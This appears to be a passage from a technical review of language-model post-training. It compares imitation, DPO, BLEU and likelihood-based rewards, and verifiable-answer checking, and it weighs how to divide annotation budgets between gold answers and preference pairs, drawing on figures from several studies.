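Imitation alone beat DPO without an imitation stage in three of four comparisons, though both Arena-Hard differences are within the margin of error. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss, because DPO used only the model's own answers, while imitation used answers from DeepSeek-V3, which scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard.

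### What each use added

The gains at each step show how much the references contributed:

| Step | Llama-3-8B, AE | Llama-3-8B, AH | Qwen2.5-7B, AE | Qwen2.5-7B, AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the references | +28.9 | +15.1 | +34.4 | +33.1 |
| Ranking by the model, no reference | +13.6 | +11.6 | +16.3 | +15.3 |
| Showing the judge the reference | +5.6 | +4.9 | +4.9 | +2.3 |

The references helped much more as texts to imitate than as a guide for the judge. Llama gained 19.2 points on AlpacaEval after imitation, and 13.6 of those points came from ranking without a reference.

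Imitation came first, when the models had most to learn, so the order of the stages favours it. The model had also learned from DeepSeek-V3's answers before it judged any outputs, so even its rankings without a reference drew on those answers indirectly. Shi and colleagues didn't include a run that used the references only for judging, with no imitation stage. Such a run would show how much judging with references helps on its own.

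How the ranker used the reference also mattered. Ranking by ROUGE, as BRIO had done, added only 2.5 points to Llama's AlpacaEval score. Ranking by the model's own judgement, without any reference, worked much better than ranking by word overlap with a good reference. On Arena-Hard, the difference was small for Llama and 4.4 points for Qwen.

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model:

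| Training of Llama-3-8B | AE | AH |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of GPT-4o-mini | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| Then ranking by the model, no reference | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| Then ranking by the model with the reference | 44.4 | 58.3 |

On AlpacaEval, imitation now added less than four points, and showing the judge the reference added 1.8. On Arena-Hard, showing the judge the reference added 16.6 points, compared with 4.9 for DeepSeek-V3's better references. It is unclear why, and separate training runs can differ by chance, so this single result is weak evidence that poor references are especially useful for judging.

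LLM judges scored every test, with no human comparisons of the trained models. In the most successful runs, a model had also ranked the training data, so some of the gains may reflect preferences that the ranking model and the judges share.

### What a judge gains from a reference

In a separate test of the judges, Shi and colleagues measured how often 11 open-weight models picked the same answer as human annotators on five sets of comparisons. GPT-4o wrote most of the references. Adding these references to an existing prompt raised average agreement only from 72.3% to 74.0%. When the judges wrote their own references instead, average agreement was 73.3%.

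Without a reference, the judges' accuracy was 73.7%. It rose to 79.1% when the team's own prompt included a reference, with instructions to check facts against it and mark down material that went beyond it. Agreement between judges also rose, from 76.6% of cases to 81.4%.

Weaker judges gained the most, probably because the reference supplies knowledge that a small model lacks. Llama-3-8B improved from 72.3% to 77.5%, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B stayed at about 86%. In the training experiments, references also substantially improved results on coding and maths, where an answer is often plainly right or wrong. They helped Qwen less on creative tasks, perhaps because a good story can differ from the reference in almost every respect.

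The evidence that references also help the strongest judges is weaker. On a set of 319 deliberately misleading comparisons, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, a gain of about five comparisons, after a co-author rewrote 23 of the references. GPT-4o had misjudged all 23 of the corresponding comparisons, so the rewriting could hardly have lowered its score.

### Word overlap as a reward

The poor result for ROUGE might suggest that word overlap is too crude for training chat models. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found that it can work surprisingly well when the model hasn't already imitated the references. They used BLEU as the reward for reinforcement learning with GRPO. If *p*ₙ is the share of an output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, the standard form of BLEU is:

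$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor *B* is 1 for outputs at least as long as the reference and smaller for shorter ones.

Word overlap with a reference can reflect factual accuracy as well as style. One user asked for the world population in 2000, in both Ukrainian and English. An answer that correctly gave 6.1 billion scored 0.18 because the number and headings matched the reference, while an answer with a wrong number scored 0.10. Across 889 comparisons from a chatbot site, BLEU with five references matched users' preferences 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with eight billion parameters and 65.1% for choosing the longer answer.

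For training, Chang and colleagues used the 5,000 instructions on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. Imitation used the same references. The table shows average scores on four sets of instructions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
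| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with BLEU, 1,250 steps | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model, 1,250 steps | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

After one pass through the data, imitation did much worse than BLEU on the larger Qwen model. With as many training steps as GRPO, it did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama, which had already gone through a round of imitation. GRPO also has to generate eight answers to each instruction, so equal steps don't make the methods equivalent. But both methods used the same references, and using them for judging brought no clear advantage in overall quality.

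The BLEU reward may have helped with accuracy. On a set of factual questions, an automatic check against web searches supported 63.9% of the claims in the BLEU model's answers, compared with 57.2% for the imitation model and 56.0% for the model trained with a reward model. The imitation model seems to be the one trained for a single pass over the data, so longer training might have narrowed the gap. Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions. One rated the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. They didn't compare either version with imitation.

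BLEU is much less reliable for maths, where the same result can be written in many ways. It also depends heavily on the style of the references. In a smaller experiment, training Qwen2.5-7B with the original references gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 34.6 for references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was hardly better than no training. Gemini was one of the strongest models available, but its references were several times as long as typical answers. Chang and colleagues suggest that the many unmatched phrases in such long texts obscure the useful ones.

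### Checking only the final answer

In maths and programming, developers can avoid this problem by checking only the part of the output that has to be right. In maths, the model reasons in its own words, then a program extracts its final answer and compares it with the reference. The whole output gets a reward of 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. For code, the checking program usually runs tests instead. Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

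Answer checking, unlike imitation, gives credit to any line of reasoning that reaches the right result. This matters most when the reference has no reasoning to imitate. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model solved 17.1% of the MATH competition problems before training. Imitating the final answers, without reasoning, lowered this to 14.4%, while reinforcement learning with answer checking raised it to 42.7%. Imitating complete solutions would have been a stronger baseline.

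Even a simple check can go wrong. A program that compares characters would reject "8/5" when the reference is "1.6", although the two are equal. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) uses expert-written references to check answers in other subjects and warns that extracting and matching answers can introduce errors. It also allows a reward model to do the comparison, which is more flexible but adds errors of its own.

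Answer checking also needs a model that is sometimes right. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 synthetic tasks about diagnosing failures in AI training, scored by a program that gave partial credit. Imitating 1,200 gold demonstrations raised the score on the hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while GRPO from the same starting model reached only 0.314. The GRPO run had only 15 steps, so it doesn't show what longer training could do. But reinforcement learning after imitation also added little. Most remaining errors were the same in every sample, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

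### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference more likely

A reference can also judge reasoning without a program that recognises correct answers. In Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, the model writes its reasoning *e*, and the training program then inserts the reference answer *y*\* in place of the model's own. The reward is the probability that the model gives to the reference after that reasoning. If only one string counts as correct, this equals the average reward from exact checking:

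$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x, e)}\bigl[\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]\bigr] = p(y^* \mid x, e)$$

Suppose that after some reasoning the model would answer "8/5" with a probability of 0.3 and "1.6" with a probability of 0.5, and the reference is "8/5". Exact checking would give a reward of 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest, while the new method gives 0.3 every time. The average reward is the same, but the new method's has less random variation. Neither method rewards "1.6", whereas a checker that recognised equal numbers would give an average of 0.8.

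Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers of fewer than seven tokens. Their method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate model as the answer checker reached 65.9%. The method therefore did at least as well as a learned checker, but the experiment didn't test imitation.

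The probability of a whole reference answer is too small to use as a reward when the answer is long. If each token of a 200-token reference has a probability of one third, the whole text has a probability below 10⁻⁹⁵. One line of reasoning could make the reference 100,000 times as likely as another, and both rewards would still be practically zero. The natural logarithms of the two probabilities would differ by 11.5, which is a usable signal. *RLPR* (2025) instead averages the probabilities of the individual tokens, so it can use references of any length.

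Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on short maths answers and on long proofs. For the proofs they measured perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the reference more predictable:

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | MATH problems solved | Perplexity of reference proofs | Tokens of reasoning before a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 3.62 | 474 |
| Imitation of the answer or proof | 14.4% | 3.04 | None |
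| Exact answer checking | 42.7% | – | – |
| Probability of the reference | 44.2% | 3.62 | 470 |
| Log-probability of the reference | 43.3% | 3.04 | 9 |

On short answers, both likelihood rewards matched exact checking when the model used greedy decoding. On proofs, the plain probability taught the model nothing, and the log-probability did no better than imitation. The update for the log-probability reward explains why it ended up so close to imitation:

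$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\bigl[\log p(y^* \mid x, e)\,\nabla \log p(e \mid x) + \nabla \log p(y^* \mid x, e)\bigr]$$

The first term trains the reasoning, and the second is ordinary imitation of the reference. Before training, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower probability of the reference, so the model learned to write almost no reasoning, which left only the imitation term. Penalizing short reasoning kept it longer but made the results worse.

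Perplexity favours imitation in this comparison because it measures exactly what imitation trains. Nobody checked whether the models could write better proofs. Longer training may also change the result. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues trained about ten times as long with a related reward and eventually did better than imitation on long answers.

Several newer methods combine likelihood with checking. *GeneralThinker* (2026) adds the log-probability of the reference to a right-or-wrong reward, so it can distinguish between attempts even when all of them failed. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) measures how likely the model is to produce the reference after its own answer, which gives partial credit to answers consistent with the reference. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026)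 describes NOVER, which uses perplexity to rank several lines of reasoning for the same question. NOVER is a direct counterpart to BRIO's idea because it uses the reference and the model's own probabilities to order the candidates.

### When many answers are right

All these likelihood rewards still favour one particular wording. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, studied what a model can learn from references when many other answers are equally good. They argue that a model only needs to produce one correct answer, whereas imitation also trains it to match how often the writer of the references chose each correct answer.

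Learning the writer's habits can be much harder than learning what is correct. Suppose ten questions have three right answers each, and a single rule defines which answers are right. A writer might use one, two or all three of the right answers to each question. That allows seven combinations per question, or 7¹⁰ ≈ 282 million possible writers, even if each writer picks equally among the answers they use.

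Joshi and colleagues proved that imitation can fail in such cases even when there are few possible rules of correctness. Their alternative tries to learn the rule from the same references. If the references are always correct, the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. This supports using references to learn how to judge, but their method generally requires too much computation, according to *Entropy Regularization* (2026). As a practical alternative, the paper adds to the ordinary imitation loss a term that depends on how widely the model spreads its probability.

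Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train a judge from references in another way. The same model acts as writer and critic. The writer reasons and answers a question, then the critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks out the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for a correct pick, and the writer earns one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's. Both get a partial reward for a tie, to keep training stable as the writer improves.

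Cai and colleagues compared this with several other methods that had only references, including imitation and DPO with the expert's answer as the chosen one. Their method was 13.7 points more accurate on Countdown, a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, and almost matched exact answer checking. It also led by 8.2 points on harder maths problems and by 19.1 points in win rate on poetry. GPT-5 judged the poems, and a critic that picks out the expert's answer might reward an expert-like style as well as quality. The Countdown result avoids this weakness because a program can check whether the numbers make 24.

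## How should effort be divided between gold answers and comparisons?

If a developer starts from a base model, one that has only been pretrained, and can afford fewer than about 1,000 examples, it works best to make them all gold answers. With a larger budget, it usually works better to train on a modest number of gold answers and then on a larger number of preference pairs. This advice assumes that comparisons and gold answers are paid for from the same budget. If comparisons cost almost nothing, ranking can help even when there is little data.

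### One budget for two kinds of data

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, used more than 1,000 training runs to find the best split. They measured the budget in examples, each either a gold answer to imitate or a preference pair, and used the pairs mostly for DPO. With a budget of 10,000 and an imitation share of 25%, a model first imitated 2,500 gold answers and then trained on 7,500 pairs. They tried shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% and budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving grade-school maths problems from GSM8K.

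Below 1,000 examples, imitation alone did best. As the budget grew, larger shares of preference pairs tended to do better, as long as the model had imitated some gold answers first. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a 25% imitation share (1,250 gold answers and 3,750 pairs) did about as well as 20,000 with a 75% share (15,000 gold answers and 5,000 pairs). The 13,750 extra gold answers brought no clear benefit, so imitation had probably taught the models most of what it could well before they had trained on all 15,000.

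KTO and DPO showed similar patterns. But on some reasoning tasks, such as maths, even the best split was only modestly better than imitation alone. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers and also annotated the maths data, so its biases may have influenced several of these results.

### Why preference training on a base model fails at maths

Small base models improved little or not at all on any task when trained on preference pairs without imitating gold answers first. Larger ones eventually improved at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly at maths. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Spending less than 10% of the budget on gold solutions was enough to raise GSM8K results by 15–20%.

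They illustrate the difference with a problem about a pair of boots. Two pairs of heels together cost five dollars less than the boots. One pair costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The table shows how four versions of Llama 3.1 8B answered, along with the average length of their responses to 50 problems:

| Training | Response to the boots problem | Average length in characters |
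|---|---|---|
| None | $200, without any steps | 289 |
| 10,000 pairs | Numbered steps that repeat the same line and reach no answer | 568 |
| 1,000 gold solutions | Clear steps, but subtracts the five dollars and gets $94 | 426 |
| 1,000 gold solutions, then 9,000 pairs | Clear steps and the right answer | 446 |

The gold solutions taught the model to work in steps, and the version also trained on pairs got the arithmetic right. The training solutions averaged 457 characters, so the model trained only on pairs had learned to write long answers without learning the format.

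Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the failure to DPO's reference policy, which here was a base model that often answered without reasoning. Lowering β to weaken its influence improved the maths results only slightly, so the reference policy probably isn't the whole explanation.

Another likely reason is that both answers in a pair often had the same format. A version of Llama that had already imitated 1,000 solutions wrote the candidates, and GPT-4o scored them for correctness and format. Suppose *s* is the probability that the model works in steps at all, and *c*(*y*) is the probability of a particular solution once it does. If both answers are written in steps, the difference between their log-probabilities is:

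$$\bigl[\log s + \log c(y^+)\bigr] - \bigl[\log s + \log c(y^-)\bigr] = \log c(y^+) - \log c(y^-)$$

The probability *s* of working in steps cancels out, as does the reference policy's equivalent, so DPO doesn't directly train the model to work in steps more often. The imitation loss does, because it includes −log *s*. Suppose a model works in steps 10% of the time, gets half of those solutions right and fails whenever it skips the steps. Its accuracy is 5%. If comparisons raised the success rate of its stepwise solutions from 50% to 80%, accuracy would reach only 8%. If imitation first raised *s* to 95%, the same improvement would bring accuracy to 76%.

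The origin of the pairs also complicates the comparison. The run without gold answers still depended on 1,000 of them indirectly, because the model that wrote its candidates had been trained on them. Once Llama 3.1 8B had imitated 1,000 solutions itself, it closely resembled that model, so the pairs contained mistakes it was likely to make. Imitation may therefore have helped partly by making the pairs closer to on-policy.

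Reinforcement learning can have a cold start too. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, studied a simplified learner that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. Imitation corrects each decision separately, while reinforcement learning gives a reward only if the whole series is right. If each decision is right with probability *P*, a series of *T* decisions earns a reward with probability:

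$$P^T$$

A learner that must make six two-way decisions gets them all right 1.6% of the time if it guesses, and 53% of the time if it gets 90% of decisions right. Imitation helps early in training, when rewards are rare. Patel and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K. However, some recent reasoning models have improved through reinforcement learning without any imitation stage.

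### Why ranking can still help with little data

The advice to rely on imitation when data is scarce seems to conflict with two earlier results. RESCUE, which ranked explained labels, had its largest advantage over imitation with its smallest training set. BRIO-Few, a version of BRIO for small amounts of data, improved a summariser with just 100 articles. But the three studies asked different questions:

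| Study | Starting model | Alternative to ranking | Gold answers given up for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESCUE | Llama-2-7B, not yet trained on the task | Imitation on the same inputs | None |
| BRIO-Few | A summariser already trained by imitation | No further training | None |
| *Balancing the Budget* | A base model | Imitation of more gold answers | One for every pair |

With 2,000 inputs, RESCUE's imitation model and ranking model both learned from 2,000 human answers. The ranking model also had four machine-written candidates for each input, and ranking them required only the gold labels. In the budget study, a model given 1,000 pairs out of a budget of 2,000 would have had only 1,000 gold answers. Imitation alone won in that study below 1,000 examples, but RESCUE's smallest training set was larger than that, so the two results don't cover the same range.

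BRIO-Few started from BART, which had already learned from the 287,000 training articles of CNN/DailyMail. Liu and colleagues trained BART to rank its own summaries of 100 articles from the same training set. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 to 45.81, about 44% of the gain BRIO achieved with the full data. BART had most likely already imitated the reference summaries of these articles, so the improvement probably came from the comparisons rather than from new gold answers.

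The figure of 100 excludes another 1,000 articles that Liu and colleagues used to choose the training settings. Results also varied by data set. On XSum, improving on PEGASUS took at least 1,000 training articles, and ROUGE-1 rose only from 47.46 to 47.95.

A developer with few gold answers can therefore use each one for both imitation and ranking. Raghavendra and colleagues avoided using the same prompt in both stages because their early experiments had gone worse when they did. RESCUE and BRIO apply both losses together instead of in separate stages, which may be why reusing inputs worked for them.

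### What gold answers and comparisons cost

A gold answer and a preference pair rarely cost the same. For the maths data, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each gold solution from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each preference annotation, so $10 would buy about 4,300 solutions or 9,100 annotations. The annotation price seems to cover only GPT-4o's judgement, since a Llama model wrote the candidates.

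Human work costs hundreds of times as much. Raghavendra and colleagues cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a preference judgement. They describe this as a cost ratio between 1:1 and 2:1, but at these prices a written answer costs 0.75 to 1.5 times as much as a judgement. The real ratio depends on the task, since an expert's solution to a hard problem can take far longer to write than to judge.

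The results for maths and instruction following were also recalculated at cost ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Relying mainly on gold answers was worthwhile only when the budget was small or a gold answer was much cheaper than a comparison. In most other cases, it was better to buy some gold answers first and spend the rest of the budget on comparisons.

In Patel and colleagues' model, errors in the gold answers shift the best split towards reinforcement learning, partly because they added errors to the gold answers but not to the rewards. They also found that the best share for reinforcement learning can both rise and fall as the total budget grows, so a rule that holds for one range of budgets may not hold for larger ones.

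### How exact does the split have to be?

A follow-up on the same four tasks suggests that several splits often work about equally well. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 14 billion parameters on budgets of up to 15,000 examples. The splits that scored within 10% of the best one for a given model and budget covered 55–75% of the possible range on most tasks.

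That tolerance is generous, because if a model trained with the best split solves 80% of maths problems, a split whose model solves 72% still counts as nearly as good. Some ranges were also wide because no split helped much. For example, Qwen2.5 7B was already good at giving helpful answers before training.

Both studies found that preference training without imitation did worse than a mixture of the two. The follow-up is less clear about the threshold of 1,000 examples, because the ranking of the splits often changed from one budget to the next below 5,000. Wang, Verma and colleagues therefore left these budgets out of their main analysis. Imitation plausibly has a general advantage when there is very little data, but the exact point at which preference pairs become worthwhile is uncertain.

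An even split seems a safe default, but it often missed the best range when the tolerance was 5%. Wang, Verma and colleagues had more success with a small model as a guide. They trained it with all five splits, kept those that came close to its best score, and used them to choose a split for a larger model:

| Model family and task | Even split within 5% of the best | Split from a small model within 5% |
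|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 20% of cases | 95% |
| Llama, following instructions | 40% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, following instructions | 60% | 90% |

The five trials on a one-billion-parameter model, with 10,000 examples each, cost about $2.10 in computing, the same as one run of an eight-billion-parameter model. But one trial uses only gold answers and another uses only pairs, so a developer with a budget of 10,000 examples would need 10,000 of each, twice that budget. The method is practical for someone who already has similar data, but less so for someone deciding what to buy.

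The size and prior training of the model also affect the choice. Li, whose comparison of DPO variants found no clear winner, also compared DPO with imitation on GSM8K. These models had already had instruction tuning:

| Model | Before training | Imitation | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% |

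Imitation worked better for the two smaller models, and DPO worked better for the largest. The 3B model scored low mostly because it didn't use the required answer format. Before training, it solved 62.9% of the problems when answers in other formats were counted. The 7B model gained almost nothing from imitating the gold answers, so it had more to gain from comparisons. This suggests that a developer should judge the need for gold answers by what the model can already do rather than by the number of examples alone.

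The best division also depends on whether the model will face problems like those in its training data. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, divided eight passes through the training data between imitation and reinforcement learning. One to three passes of imitation followed by reinforcement learning usually gave the best results on unfamiliar biological problems. For one model on a DNA task, accuracy reached about 78% with such a mixture and 71% with imitation alone. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the mixture. Larger shares of imitation were better for problems like those in the training data. These models learned from rewards, not preference pairs, and a pass of reinforcement learning takes more computation than a pass of imitation, so comparing equal numbers of passes favours reinforcement learning.

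### Generating candidates, judging them and training on them

Computing also costs money. Raghavendra and colleagues leave it out of their budgets because they estimate it at $0.00001 per example, but their own figures of $1.75 per GPU-hour and 10,000 examples per hour give $0.000175. Wang, Verma and colleagues estimate between $0.00002 per example for imitation with a one-billion-parameter model and $0.0003 for DPO with an eight-billion-parameter model. These amounts are negligible beside the cost of human annotation, but $0.0003 is more than a quarter of the cost of a preference annotation from GPT-4o.

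DPO takes two to three times as much GPU time as imitation, since it processes two answers and compares the model with the reference policy. When Wang, Verma and colleagues set the maths budget in GPU time instead of examples, the split mattered much more. For the smallest Llama model, only one of the splits they tried came within 10% of the best score.

Five candidates form ten pairs, so the number of judgements can grow much faster than the number of inputs. In Shi and colleagues' 2026 pipeline, the model judged its own outputs. Paying $0.0011 for each of those 600,000 judgements would have cost $660, far more than the reference answers. Scoring each candidate separately takes five judgements per input, and ROUGE or a label check needs no judge.

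Even when ranking candidates takes no effort, generating them does. BRIO used 16 summaries for each CNN/DailyMail training article, about 4.6 million in total, and one pass through the training data took around 20 hours on four GPUs. BRIO-Few needed only 1,600 summaries for its 100 training articles. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) found that, when the computation for reinforcement learning was fixed, runs that used too much of it to generate candidates learned too little from them, while runs that used too much to update the model explored too few. A learned judge also uses some of this computation.

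Ranking several candidates at once also takes a lot of memory. In RESCUE, Wang, Zheng and colleagues could rank at most five per input on four A100 GPUs, which were among the most powerful available when they began. Each GPU could handle only one input at a time, so they combined 16 rounds of calculations before each update to reach a batch of 64. Accuracy had stopped improving at three or four candidates, so a larger set would have used more memory without an obvious benefit.
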